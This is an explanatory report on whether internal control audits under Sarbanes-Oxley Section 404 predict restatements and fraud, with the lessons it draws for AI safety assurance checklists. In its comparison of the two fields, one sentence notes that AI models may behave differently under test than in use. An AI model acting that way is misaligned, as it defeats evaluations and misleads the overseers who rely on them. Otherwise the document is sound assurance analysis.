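# Do Control Checklists Reduce Failures? Evidence from Internal Control Audits and What It Means for AI Safety Assurance

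## Controls, control audits and three questions about failure

A control is a procedure or technical safeguard that an organisation uses to prevent a failure or catch it in time. Many schemes for assuring that AI systems are safe start from a list of what an organisation's controls must achieve. An assessor checks a developer against the list, assuming that developers who meet it will have fewer failures than those who do not. The largest body of evidence on that assumption comes from accounting. Since 2004, the larger US public companies have had to pay an outside auditor to test the controls behind their published accounts, and to publish the verdict. Researchers can compare those verdicts with what happened afterwards, because companies must publicly correct seriously wrong accounts, some of which turn out to be fraudulent.

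### Controls, objectives and frameworks

A clerk who pays suppliers might pay an invented invoice into a private account, or pay a real one twice by mistake. The usual control requires two people to approve every payment. The clerk prepares it, and a manager checks the order and the delivery note before releasing the money. The Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a primer from a policy group affiliated with the American Institute of CPAs, gives two reasons why the second person helps. Two people are less likely to collude than one person is to cheat alone, and they are less likely to make the same mistake. Accountants call this principle segregation of duties.

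The rule serves a control objective, which states what the control must achieve but not how. Here the objective might be that money leaves the company only for goods that the company ordered and received. Requiring two approvals is one way to meet it. A firm with a single bookkeeper cannot split the job, so its owner might review the bank statement every week instead. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for audits of controls, auditors of US public companies are to judge such substitutes by whether they work.

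An AI developer can reason the same way. Suppose the objective is that no model reaches users until somebody competent has measured its dangerous abilities and judged the risk acceptable. One control that would serve is a release system that refuses to deploy a model until the head of safety has signed an evaluation report on that exact version. Another developer might give outside testers a veto. (None of this is "AI control" in the sense of the research field of that name, which studies how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage.)

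A control framework is a structured list of control objectives. It becomes a control checklist when someone uses it to assess an organisation. The best-known framework for company accounts comes from COSO, a committee of professional bodies, which published it in 1992 and revised it in 2013. Its five components are the control environment (the organisation's standards and structures, and the example its leaders set), risk assessment, control activities (such as approvals and reconciliations), information and communication, and monitoring. Frameworks for AI include the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

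An entity-level control acts across the whole organisation. The Center for Audit Quality's examples are an audit committee (the board members who oversee the accounts) and a finance chief who compares each month's spending with the budget. A process-level control covers one account, transaction type or process, such as the two approvals. At an AI developer, a board with the power to stop any release would be an entity-level control, and the signed evaluation report would be a process-level one. Entity-level controls are often less precise. The PCAOB notes that some affect the chance of catching an error only indirectly, while a few are precise enough that the auditor need not test the controls beneath them.

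A control can fail in its design or in its operation, and auditors test both. Design effectiveness means that the control would meet its objective if people carried it out as described. Operating effectiveness means that people did carry it out as described, and had the authority and competence to do so. A two-approval rule that exempts payments under $10,000 is badly designed if a clerk can split a large invoice into small ones. Even if invoices can't be split, the rule fails in operation when a manager approves fifty payments without reading them. The evaluation report has a design flaw if the developer requires tests only on an early version of the model, and an operating flaw if the person who signs it cannot tell a good evaluation from a poor one. An assessor can learn a good deal about design from documents, but needs evidence of what people did to assess operation.

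### Section 404

American law required companies to have accounting controls long before it required them to report publicly on those controls. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 obliged every company that files accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, to maintain a system of accounting controls. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, point out that before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies other than banks had to disclose serious control problems publicly only when they changed auditors. Congress passed the Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

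Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess whether the company's internal control over financial reporting was effective at the end of each fiscal year. These controls are meant to keep the published accounts free of material error and fraud, where "material" means large enough to matter to an investor. Under 404(b), the company's outside auditor must also attest to management's assessment. In practice, the auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion on them directly. Section 404(c), which Congress added in 2010, exempts smaller companies from the outside attestation but not from management's assessment.

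Before Section 404, auditors tested the accounts that the reporting process produced. Now they also test the process itself. Hermanson, Ivancevich and Ivancevich (2007) describe this change in *IT-Related Material Weaknesses In Internal Control* and explain the logic behind it, which is that companies with stronger controls should commit less fraud and make fewer unintentional errors. AI control frameworks rest on the same logic.

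The GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the line between covered and exempt companies has moved several times. Companies with at least $75 million of shares in public hands (their "public float") have needed the attestation since 2004. The SEC repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies below that threshold until Congress exempted them permanently in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted "emerging growth companies", newly listed firms below a revenue ceiling, for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC, with young biotechnology firms in mind, exempted companies with a float under $700 million and revenue under $100 million.

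In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much larger exemption. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would keep the attestation only for companies that have filed reports for at least five years and have had a public float of $2 billion or more for two consecutive years. The accompanying SEC fact sheet, *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), says that 19.2% of public companies would meet that test, though they account for 93.5% of all public float. Exempt companies would still have auditors, who in an ordinary audit of the accounts must understand the relevant controls and tell the company in writing about any serious weakness they find. Exempt companies avoid only the systematic testing and the published opinion, so comparing them with covered companies measures something narrower than the difference between audited controls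 and no controls.

People often call the 404(b) work an "internal control audit", which is easy to confuse with internal audit. Internal audit is a company department, staffed by employees or contractors, that reviews whatever management and the board ask it to. An independent accounting firm performs the control audit. The two are also subject to different rules. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) reports a dispute over whether newly listed companies should have up to five years to set up an internal audit function. The outside auditor regards a good internal audit department as one of the company's entity-level controls, and may use its work after judging how competent and objective its staff are. The outside audit itself is not one of the company's controls.

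### What an auditor finds and what the public sees

AS 2201 grades control problems by severity. A deficiency exists when the design or operation of a control does not let staff, in the normal course of their work, prevent misstatements or detect them in time. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that creates a "reasonable possibility" that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. The original 2004 standard, which the PCAOB replaced in 2007, set the threshold at "more than a remote likelihood". A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but important enough to deserve the attention of those who oversee the company's reporting.

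The auditor tells management about every deficiency found and tells the audit committee about the significant ones. Only material weaknesses go into the published report. If there is even one, the auditor must give an adverse opinion, which states that the company's controls were not effective. Otherwise, the opinion is clean. A company with several significant deficiencies can therefore publish the same clean report as a company with none, and researchers who work from public reports cannot tell the two companies apart.

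An auditor can find a material weakness even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Hermanson and colleagues, who read the reports of 109 companies with weaknesses in their information technology, describe one such case and one in which misstatements had already occurred. At Warwick Valley Telephone, the ledger software let users post adjustments to closed accounting periods. This flaw had not led to any correction of the accounts, but the company reported a material weakness because a serious misstatement could follow. At Computer Network Technology, staff could get into the inventory records and make wrong entries, and the weakness had already contributed to material misstatements.

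Control problems are more often mundane. Ge and McVay studied 261 companies that disclosed material weaknesses between August 2002 and November 2004. These disclosures came before the control audits began, under a separate rule that makes executives certify their company's reports. Ge and McVay counted 493 distinct deficiencies. The most common type was problems with particular accounts, such as inventory or money owed by customers, followed by training problems, typically too few qualified accounting staff.

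Studies in this literature usually define failure as a restatement, which is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Companies often announce restatements on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news, which gives them a date. Some studies instead count frauds or SEC enforcement cases. None of these measures is complete, because a misstatement that nobody discovers looks the same in the data as a year of correct accounts.

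### Three questions

Writers on control audits tend to treat the evidence as if it all bore on one question. There are at least three, and the answers can differ:

- Does a reported weakness predict failure?
- Does a clean report predict the absence of failure?
- Does requiring controls, or an audit of them, cause fewer failures?

An invented example shows how much the answers to the first two questions can differ. Of 1,000 companies, 20 fail within a few years. Auditors had reported a material weakness at 100 of the 1,000, including 6 of the 20 that failed.

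| | Failed later | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged with a material weakness | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Clean report | 14 | 886 | 900 |
| All companies | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of failures that auditors flagged beforehand, which was 6 of 20, or 30%. Predictive value is the share of flagged companies that went on to fail, which was 6 of 100, or 6%. Among the 900 companies with clean reports, 14 failed, or 1.6%. Flagged companies thus failed almost four times as often as the rest, so a lender or an insurer has good reason to heed the flag. Yet 70% of the failures happened at companies with clean reports, and a clean report lowered a company's estimated chance of failure only from 2%, the rate across all companies, to 1.6%. The table therefore supports both advocates of control audits, who can cite the almost fourfold difference, and critics, who can cite the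 70%.

The predictive value is low largely because failures are rare. Even if the 100 flags had included all 20 failures, it would have been only 20%. If failures were ten times rarer, at 2 in 1,000, 100 flags with the same sensitivity of 30% would have a predictive value of 0.6%. Forecasts of rare disasters based on control reports will likely have similarly low predictive values.

A flagged company that stays out of trouble may still have been flagged correctly, because a material weakness is by definition only a possibility of misstatement. The company may also repair the weakness. Computer Network Technology, for example, disclosed that it had redesigned its faulty access controls. If a repair prevents a failure, the flagged company is still counted among the 94 in the table. Some flags, however, follow a failure that has already come to light, because AS 2201 lists a restatement to correct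 a material misstatement as one indicator of a material weakness. A study that does not separate later failures from earlier ones will credit auditors with predicting failures they already knew about.

Auditors do not offer clean reports as forecasts. Their opinion covers controls on one day, the last of the fiscal year. If a company replaces a bad control in the autumn and the new one runs long enough for the auditor to test it, the auditor can give the opinion on controls without testing the old one. Every report must also state that controls may become inadequate later as conditions change or as people stop following the procedures. Even effective controls give only what the profession calls reasonable assurance. The Center for Audit Quality's guide acknowledges that collusion, or executives who override the rules, can defeat a well-designed system. Investors may still read a clean report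 as a promise about next year, so it is fair to ask how reliable it is for that purpose.

The table does not show causes. Ge and McVay found that companies disclosing material weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others. A shortage of accountants at a struggling company may well lead it both to report weak controls and to get its accounts wrong. In that case, a new approval form would change little, but hiring two good accountants might help a lot. Conversely, if the prospect of an audit made every company fix its worst weaknesses before year-end, all the reports would be clean and predict nothing, even though the requirement had done a great deal of good. To find out what a requirement causes, researchers have to compare similar companies with and without it, which the changing exemptions from 404(b) make possible. These comparisons mainly test the effect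 of the outside audit, because public companies with or without the exemption must keep controls and have management assess them.

The answer that matters depends on who is asking. A customer choosing between two AI developers could use a control report that predicts trouble, even without knowing why it does. A government considering whether to make a control framework compulsory needs to know whether compulsion reduces failures, and a fourfold difference between flagged and unflagged companies is not enough to show that.

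Accounting can help answer these questions because it has public signals that are required by law and audited by an outsider, followed in some cases by a failure with a known date. The study of AI assurance mostly lacks such evidence. But the two fields differ greatly. Accounts follow written rules, so an auditor can say what a material misstatement is, and a company that has made one can usually correct it. AI has no agreed equivalent of a misstatement, and some of the harms that people fear from it cannot be undone. AI models also change from one release to the next and, unlike a ledger, may behave differently under test than in use.

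## Do companies that report weak controls fail more often later?

Companies that reported weak controls were more likely to fail later in the years that researchers have studied most closely. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2015) compared auditors' reports for 2004 to 2007 with frauds revealed later. A company with a material weakness was 2.7 times as likely as a similar company without one to face a fraud case within three years. But only about one in forty reports of a material weakness was followed by a fraud case, and most frauds emerged at companies with clean reports. Studies of restatements and smaller accounting errors mostly find the same pattern, though some of them partly measure how auditors react to failures that are already public.

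### Errors and restatements

Much of the early research looked at errors in accruals, the adjustments accountants make when they record sales before customers pay and costs before bills arrive. These adjustments make a company's profit for the year differ from the cash it took in. Many are estimates, such as the share of customers' debts that will never be paid. Accrual quality is how closely the estimates match the cash that eventually moves. Researchers usually measure it with Dechow and Dichev's 2002 method, predicting a company's accruals from its cash flows in the previous, current and following years, then taking the spread of the prediction errors over five years. A wide spread means poor quality.

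Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Accruals quality and internal control over financial reporting*, studied 705 companies that disclosed a material weakness between August 2002 and November 2005. These companies generally had poorly estimated accruals that did not turn into cash. Donelson and colleagues point out in their review that the link between material weaknesses and poor accruals came from company-wide weaknesses and did not appear in disclosures made under Section 404, the ones auditors check.

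Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2006), in *The Effect of SOX Internal Control Deficiencies and Their Remediation*, found noisier accruals at companies that reported control problems. Some accruals were unusually high and others unusually low. Executives who falsify accounts usually want profits to look bigger, so this pattern suggests honest mistakes more than manipulation. Chan, Farrell and Lee (2008), in *Earnings Management of Firms Reporting Material Internal Control Weaknesses under Section 404*, looked for manipulation more directly and found only mild evidence of it.

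Skaife and colleagues also followed companies over time and found that accrual quality improved at companies whose auditors confirmed that they had repaired their controls, relative to companies that had not. This is better evidence that controls matter than a comparison of weak and strong companies in a single year, because permanent differences between companies cannot explain a change. It is still not conclusive, because a capable new finance chief may improve both the controls and the accounting estimates.

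Restatements are closer to what most people would call a failure. Chan and colleagues found that companies with material weaknesses restated their accounts more often, and so did Hoitash, Hoitash and Bedard in 2008, although this was not the main focus of either study. Part of the association is circular, because auditors treat a restatement as a sign of a material weakness. Suppose a company announces in January that its last accounts were wrong, and its auditor reports a material weakness in March. A researcher who pairs weaknesses with restatements by year will count this as a match, even though the auditor reported the weakness after the error was already public.

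Donelson and colleagues call this link "mechanical," and it is a large problem. They cite Scholz (2014), who found that companies disclosed material weaknesses after 88% of fraudulent restatements. Auditors also routinely amend old control reports when a company restates, so a database may show a weakness for a year in which the original report showed none.

The simplest remedy is to drop the suspect cases, as Feng and Li did in a 2010 working paper summarised by Donelson and colleagues. Companies with control weaknesses still restated their accounts more than twice as often as the rest. The link also held for restatements that hurt investors more than average, meaning that share prices fell by more than 2.3%.

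Some researchers instead keep every case and add a variable for whether the company has recently restated its accounts. *On controlling for misstatement risk* warns that this biases the results when restatements affect what is being studied. The paper's main example is audit fees, but restatements also affect auditors' opinions on controls, so dropping the suspect cases is probably safer.

### Fraud after an adverse report

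Restatements correct both mistakes and frauds, and most of these studies do not separate the two. There were good reasons to doubt that control reports would help predict fraud by top executives. Executives can order staff to ignore a control. Thomas Golden, a forensic accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, said in 2006 that once executives join in, "there is little your control system can do". An executive with a fraud to hide also has a particular incentive to fix visible weaknesses before year-end. Finally, an auditor who finds weak controls should examine the accounts harder, which might deter a fraud or expose it early.

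Donelson and colleagues tested this question with 14,093 auditor opinions on controls, each covering one company for one fiscal year ending between November 2004 and December 2007. The auditors reported a material weakness in 1,488 of them. To identify fraud, the researchers combined settled class-action lawsuits over false accounts with enforcement actions by the SEC and the Department of Justice, keeping only cases that alleged intent. They found 127 such cases, which came to light between 2005 and 2010. More than 90% named the chief executive or the chief financial officer.

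To avoid the mechanical link, they counted a fraud only if it came to light between one week and three years after the company filed its control report. The median gap was 464 days and the shortest was 40, so the auditors are unlikely to have known that the fraud would come to light.

One fraud can follow several annual reports. A fraud revealed in late 2006, for example, counts against the reports for both 2004 and 2005, so the 127 cases yield 225 company-years. The full count looks like this:

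| | Fraud revealed within three years | No fraud revealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | 36 | 1,452 | 1,488 |
| Clean report | 189 | 12,416 | 12,605 |
| All reports | 225 | 13,868 | 14,093 |

Adverse opinions caught 36 of the 225 frauds, a sensitivity of 16%. Auditors issued adverse opinions in 10.6% of all company-years, so adverse opinions handed out at random would have caught 10.6% of the frauds. Of the 1,488 adverse opinions, 36 corresponded to frauds, a predictive value of 2.4%. A clean report lowered the estimated chance of a fraud case only from 1.6%, the average for all companies, to 1.5%.

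The American Accounting Association's *Much criticized though it has been, this financial rule provides early warning* (2017), a press release on the published version of the study, gives a higher figure. It divides the 36 by the 127 cases and concludes that reports of weakness preceded almost 30% of the frauds. But the 36 are company-years, and some frauds may be counted twice. Correlations in the 2015 draft imply that auditors had flagged about 27 of the 127 frauds, or 21%, in the earliest report that could have given warning. Sensitivity counted by case was therefore somewhere between 21% and 28%.

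The table does not adjust for other differences between companies. Donelson and colleagues did so in two ways. In one, they paired each company that had a weakness with a company that had none but was about equally likely to report one, based on its size, losses, growth, mergers, bankruptcy risk and other traits. Among the 1,406 pairs, fraud later came to light at 35 of the companies with a weakness (2.49%) and 13 of the others (0.92%). The first rate is 2.7 times the second, but this ratio is imprecise because there were few frauds, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 5.

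The other method, a regression on all 14,093 reports, adjusted for the same traits. A material weakness was associated with a fraud risk 1.24 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about 78% of the average risk. Donelson and colleagues published the final version in 2017, and the estimate seems to have changed little. The press release puts the increase at 80% or 90%, and Brooks, in *Sarbanes-Oxley Is a Warning System for Fraud*, an article from the authors' business school, puts it at 90%.

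The matched comparison shows a bigger difference than the raw table, in which companies with a weakness had only 1.6 times the fraud rate of companies with clean reports. This is partly because large companies face more fraud cases but report fewer weaknesses, which hides some of the association until researchers compare companies of similar size. The choice of matches also contributes, because every company chosen as a match had gone the whole period without a material weakness, which makes the group unusually clean. An investor choosing between two similar companies would do best to use the matched figure, while the raw one is better for someone who knows only a company's control report.

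Either way, the absolute risk stays low. In Brooks's article, McInnis compares this to medical research in which eating red meat doubles the risk of a rare cancer.

### Why weak controls and fraud go together

Donelson and colleagues considered three explanations. The "specific opportunity" explanation is that managers exploit the weak process, for instance by inventing sales at a company where nobody checks sales contracts. The "general opportunity" explanation is that a company-wide weakness, such as a shortage of trained accountants, makes fraud easier anywhere in the accounts. The "management characteristic" explanation is that executives who tolerate weak controls are also more likely to commit fraud, so the weakness accompanies the fraud without enabling it.

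Which explanation is right affects what a control checklist should contain. If it is specific opportunity, each repaired process removes some risk. If it is general opportunity, a few items about staff and oversight reduce risk more than a long list of procedures. And if the cause is the executives' character, a company could meet every objective on the list without reducing its risk.

The evidence mostly goes against the idea that a weak control leads to fraud by creating an opportunity in the area it covers. Donelson and colleagues read the legal complaints and control reports for 27 frauds that were already under way when the auditor reported a weakness. The auditor had criticised the area where the fraud took place in only five of them. Most accounting frauds involve revenue, yet weaknesses in revenue controls did not predict fraud, while other weaknesses did.

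To test whether weak controls create a general opportunity for fraud, the study separated the 917 adverse reports that included an entity-level weakness from the 571 that listed only process-level ones. Companies with an entity-level weakness had about 2.4 times the usual odds of an undiscovered fraud in progress, and this result held after excluding the five frauds that matched a weak process. Process-level weaknesses alone made no detectable difference.

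That is the study's best-known finding, but it is less certain than the main result. The estimate for process-level weaknesses is consistent with anything from just over a third of the usual odds to double the usual odds. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the difference between entity-level and process-level weaknesses falls just short of statistical significance.

The finding also depends on counting only frauds already in progress. The draft's correlations imply that, of the 36 adverse reports that came before a fraud began, about 22 included an entity-level weakness and 14 did not, which is about 2.4% of all adverse reports of each kind. The authors left out frauds that began later because a weakness can hardly provide an opportunity for fraud after it has gone. But for an investor who wants to know only whether a fraud case is likely, an entity-level weakness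 was no worse a sign than a process-level one.

The entity-level finding is mostly about whether a company employs enough good accountants. Of the 917 reports, 748 cited problems with the number, competence or training of accounting staff. Boards and audit committees hardly feature in the data. Only 33 reports cited the internal audit department and 17 the audit committee. Ge and McVay had found the same shortage of good accountants in disclosures made before control audits began.

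The authors tested whether executives' character explains the link between weak controls and fraud. If it does, weak controls should also predict misconduct for which they should offer no direct opportunity. The authors examined two kinds: fraud that began only after the control report, and misleading investors outside the accounts, for example by hiding a regulator's investigation. Neither link was statistically significant, and the authors rejected the explanation.

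The researchers may have been too quick to reject managers' character as an explanation. The estimate for later frauds was positive, and its margin of error includes more than a doubling of the odds. A dishonest chief executive could easily have poor controls and a fraud under way in the same year, which is the pattern the study found. Some entity-level weaknesses also come close to describing character, such as ethical problems among staff and doubts about the reliability of senior managers. When the researchers tested the eight types of entity-level weakness together, ethical and compliance problems were one of only two types that predicted fraud in progress. They advise caution about this result because some types were very rare and auditors often reported several at once.

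Clean reports issued after repairs also complicate the opportunity explanation. In the matched sample, 35 adverse reports came before a fraud case, and in 18 of these instances the company obtained a clean report before the fraud came to light. The authors suggest that managers may have done enough to satisfy the auditor without fixing the underlying problem.

### Whether the warning exposed the fraud

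All of these figures count only discovered frauds. If an adverse report prompts journalists, directors or lawyers to look harder, companies with weak controls will have more discovered frauds even if they commit no more than others. Lawyers may also prefer to sue a company whose auditor has already criticised it. *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015) provides some evidence for this concern. Among companies that restated their accounts, those that had reported weaknesses beforehand were more likely to face class-action lawsuits. According to Global Compliance News, the study's explanation is that earlier disclosure makes it hard for managers to claim that they did not know.

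Donelson and colleagues' main result held when they dropped the cases that rested only on private lawsuits. They also read the first legal complaint in each of the 36 instances where a fraud followed an adverse report. Only three complaints mentioned the weakness, and dropping those cases didn't change the result. Lawyers would probably have cited the report if it had helped their case. But the researchers admit that a report could have set off an investigation even if the complaint didn't mention it.

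Auditors might also have found more frauds because they worked harder after reporting a weakness. But the association remained after adjusting for unusually high audit fees in the following year, used as a sign of extra work.

Donelson and colleagues' last check does not rely on discovered frauds. It uses the F-score, a fraud score that Dechow, Ge and colleagues (2011) developed in *Predicting Material Accounting Misstatements* from figures in a company's accounts, such as unusual accruals and sales growth. A score of 1 means average risk. Companies with a material weakness averaged 1.41, against 0.60 for the companies they were matched with. Publicity about weak controls cannot raise the score, so Donelson and colleagues concluded that companies with a material weakness really did commit more fraud.

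The F-score is unreliable evidence of fraud, though. Honest mistakes also produce unusual accruals, and Skaife and colleagues had found many such mistakes at companies with weak controls, so a high score could reflect poor bookkeeping rather than fraud. The score also failed to predict the frauds in Donelson and colleagues' own data. They attribute this to its overlap with another variable, which measures sales growth, but the score was not statistically significant even without that variable. The check makes it less likely that detection explains the whole result, but it doesn't show how much detection explains.

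The other main objection is that other differences between companies cause both poor controls and fraud. Doyle, Ge and McVay (2007), in *Determinants of weaknesses in internal control over financial reporting*, examined 779 companies with material weaknesses. These companies were much like those Ge and McVay had described, but they also tended to be young, growing fast or restructuring. Financial trouble could plausibly cause both weak controls and fraud. *The use of machine learning algorithms to predict financial statement fraud* (2024) analyses 104 of the most serious SEC cases and finds that companies are more likely to commit fraud when they face financial strain or think they do.

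Matching and regression can adjust only for differences recorded in the data. Donelson and colleagues adjusted for bankruptcy risk and losses and, in further tests, for accrual quality and recent restatements, and the association held each time. They had no measure of executives' honesty or of how much executives pressured staff to meet targets. Lacking those measures matters much less for forecasting fraud than for claiming that better controls would have prevented it.

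### What newer prediction models add

Donelson and colleagues tested whether an adverse report is useful to a forecaster who already has other information. They added the F-score and common predictors of lawsuits, such as industry and share-price swings, to their regression. A material weakness was then associated with 1.06 to 1.18 percentage points of extra risk, only slightly below the original 1.24, so the control report contained information that the other predictors lacked.

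Since 2020, researchers have increasingly used machine-learning models to search large numbers of possible predictors. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues (2020), in *Using machine learning to detect misstatements*, found that accounting figures detect misstatements poorly on their own but much better when combined with data on audits and share prices. They illustrate the approach with a simple decision tree that sorts companies into groups whose chance of a misstatement ranges from 2% to 50%. The tree first splits companies by whether the auditor has issued a qualified opinion, meaning one with reservations. Such opinions normally concern the accounts, not the controls, so the tree is better evidence for the value of auditors' warnings in general than for the value of control reports.

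The same authors had very little success predicting the first year of a misstatement. Similarly, Donelson and colleagues found that material weaknesses predicted frauds already in progress but did not significantly predict frauds that began later. Both studies suggest that these warning signs reveal existing problems better than they predict new ones.

In *Predicting Material Misstatements Using Machine Learning* (2025), Parker, Jiang and colleagues reported a model that beat earlier benchmarks at forecasting misstatements one and two years ahead. They trained it on more than 59,000 observations from 2001 to 2014, according to Frost (2026), writing for Parker's university. They single out as predictors comprehensive income (a broad measure of profit), whether the company is foreign, and the interest and penalties it has set aside for disputed taxes, but not whether it had an adverse control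 report.

Control reports could still be informative, because a model may be able to work out from other data which companies have weak controls. *Predicting Internal Control Over Financial Reporting Quality*, by Navarro‐Velez, Roberts and colleagues, presents an "I-score" that estimates how likely a company is to have a material weakness in a given year. The score also predicts restatements. If one set of company data can forecast both, a forecaster may be able to get much of what a control report offers without the audit. The result also fits the suspicion that weak controls and wrong accounts share some causes.

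None of the work on these newer models repeats Donelson and colleagues' test on recent control reports, and adverse reports have become less common. Audit Analytics (2020), a firm that compiles data from company filings, found that the share of auditors' control opinions that were adverse fell from 15.9% for fiscal 2004 to 3.5% for 2010. The share had risen to 5.8% for 2021, according to Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures*. When fewer companies receive adverse reports, those reports come before a smaller share of failures unless they also become more accurate. In Donelson and colleagues' sample, companies with a material weakness had about one and a half times the average risk of a fraud case. If that was still true in 2010, the adverse reports for that year would have come before only about 5% of frauds. To match the earlier sensitivity of 16%, companies with adverse reports would have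 needed more than four times the average risk.

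## Did companies that failed have clean control reports beforehand?

Most companies that had to correct their accounts had told investors beforehand that their controls were effective. Of 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and 2010, only 134 had reported a material weakness before the restatement. Researchers who start from failures and look back at earlier control reports are measuring sensitivity, the share of failures flagged beforehand. Their work suggests that this share is low because auditors and managers missed some weaknesses and had reasons not to disclose the ones they found. Companies that had reported a weakness often fared worse after a restatement than companies that had not.

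### Weaknesses that existed but went unreported

A company may issue a clean control report because its controls are sound, because nobody found the weakness, or because somebody found it and said nothing. Researchers usually cannot tell these companies apart, because they see only what companies disclose. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, avoided this problem by studying only companies that had restated their accounts and whose errors could be linked to control weaknesses at the time. They then examined the control reports that had accompanied the original, incorrect accounts. Every company in the sample had a weakness, so any clean report was wrong.

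Rice and Weber found that only 32.4% of these companies had reported a material weakness while their accounts were misstated. The others, and their auditors, had declared the controls effective. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

That decline casts doubt on the apparent improvement in the general figures, which show adverse opinions becoming much rarer between fiscal 2004 and 2010. Rice and Weber suggest that the drop in adverse opinions may not reflect better controls, a concern the SEC has also voiced. Some of the improvement could still be real, because GAO reports that the number of restatements peaked in 2006 and did not peak again until 2021. Companies may also have repaired their most obvious weaknesses first, leaving those that were harder to find. The share reported would then have fallen without anyone becoming less honest.

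In hindsight, the clean reports look worse than they may have when the auditors signed them. Two competent auditors can disagree about whether a flaw is a material weakness, but hardly anyone will call it minor after a misstatement. Other auditors never made this judgement. *Exploring the Auditor's Role in Internal Control Misreporting* (Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka) used the PCAOB's confidential inspection data and found that auditors' failure to detect the relevant controls was a significant cause of unreported weaknesses.

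The sample is also limited to companies that restated. If an auditor finds that a company counts its inventory badly, reports a material weakness, and has the stock counted again before the accounts come out, the company publishes correct figures and never restates. The sample leaves it out, even though its control report was right. The 32.4% may therefore understate how often companies report the weaknesses they have. But the sample also leaves out companies that hid a weakness that happened to cause no misstatement, and companies whose errors nobody has found. Nobody knows how many such companies there are, and Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weaknesses that never lead to a restatement.

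*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* (Chan, Lee and Seow, 2008) compared 56 companies that admitted a material weakness only in an amended control report with 344 that reported one from the start, all in the first year of control audits. Of these companies with known weaknesses, 14% had at first failed to report them, against 68% in Rice and Weber's sample. Neither figure is the true rate for all companies, because amended reports reveal only the weaknesses that somebody noticed soon afterwards, and restatements reveal only those that led to a serious published error.

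### Which companies stayed silent

Rice and Weber also compared the companies that had reported their weaknesses with those that had not. Companies were less likely to report if they needed outside capital, were large, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor large fees for work other than the audit. They were more likely to report if they were in poor financial health, had disclosed weaknesses or restatements before, or had recently changed managers or auditors. Reporting was also more common when the auditor had put in more effort.

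Several of these patterns suggest that incentives mattered. A company that is about to borrow or sell shares has the most to lose from bad news. An auditor who also sells the client other services could lose more income by quarreling with management. A new finance chief or a new auditor can blame a weakness on a predecessor. Other patterns may have more to do with detection, since an auditor who spends more hours will probably find more problems. Rice and Weber analyzed detection and disclosure separately and concluded that incentives affected both.

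None of this proves that a particular company concealed anything. A large company has more processes to check, so its auditor could miss a weakness by mistake. Audit effort is also hard to interpret, because finding a weakness creates extra work.

The result for large audit firms is the easiest to misread. If those firms are better at catching errors before a client with weak controls publishes its accounts, many of their weak clients will never restate. The sample would then include the errors large firms missed but few of the ones they caught, so they would look worse than smaller firms even if they were better. Rice and Weber say this result in particular may not hold outside their sample.

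Other work supports most of the list. Chan, Lee and Seow found that companies that had to amend their reports also tended to be larger, to have a Big Four auditor, and to pay a larger share of their auditor's fees for non-audit work. Companies whose audit committees met more often were less likely to need an amendment. In a master's thesis, *Disclosure behavior of non-restating firms*, Janssen (2018) repeated Rice and Weber's analysis with data up to the end of 2016 and confirmed most of their findings, but found that larger companies were more likely to report their weaknesses. The effect of size therefore remains unsettled. Investors and analysts watch large companies more closely, which could push them towards disclosure.

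Janssen then replaced the restating companies that had given a warning with companies that reported a weakness and never restated. The pattern was similar, which is some evidence that the factors apply more widely. But the companies that had given no warning had still all restated, because Janssen had no other way of knowing that they had a weakness to report.

### What companies admitted afterwards

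Rice and Weber went on to study the aftermath of restatements with Biyu Wu in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a press release on that study, divides the 659 restating companies according to when they admitted that their controls were weak:

| When the company reported weak controls | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the restatement | 134 | 20% |
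| Only when it restated | 314 | 48% |
| Neither | 211 | 32% |
| All restating companies | 659 | 100% |

The 20% is lower than Rice and Weber's earlier figure largely because it includes 211 companies that never linked their errors to weak controls. Of the remaining 448 companies, 134 (30%) gave a warning. Donelson and colleagues found a similar result for fraud, where adverse reports preceded at most 36 of 127 cases.

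Companies almost always report weak controls once they have restated, as Scholz's figure of 88% for fraudulent restatements suggests. GAO cites a 2024 Center for Audit Quality study of restatement trends from 2013 to 2022, in which 97% of the control reports issued within a year of announcing a material restatement disclosed a material weakness. The same study found that adverse control reports did not predict restatements. Most earlier research found that they did, and the newer result is a reason to be cautious about that research.

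GAO drew its own sample of 100 restatements that companies had announced in 2022 and 2023. In 93 of them, management said that the company's controls had been ineffective. GAO took these statements from the filings that announced the restatements and did not check what the same companies had said a year earlier, so they don't show whether earlier control reports had warned investors.

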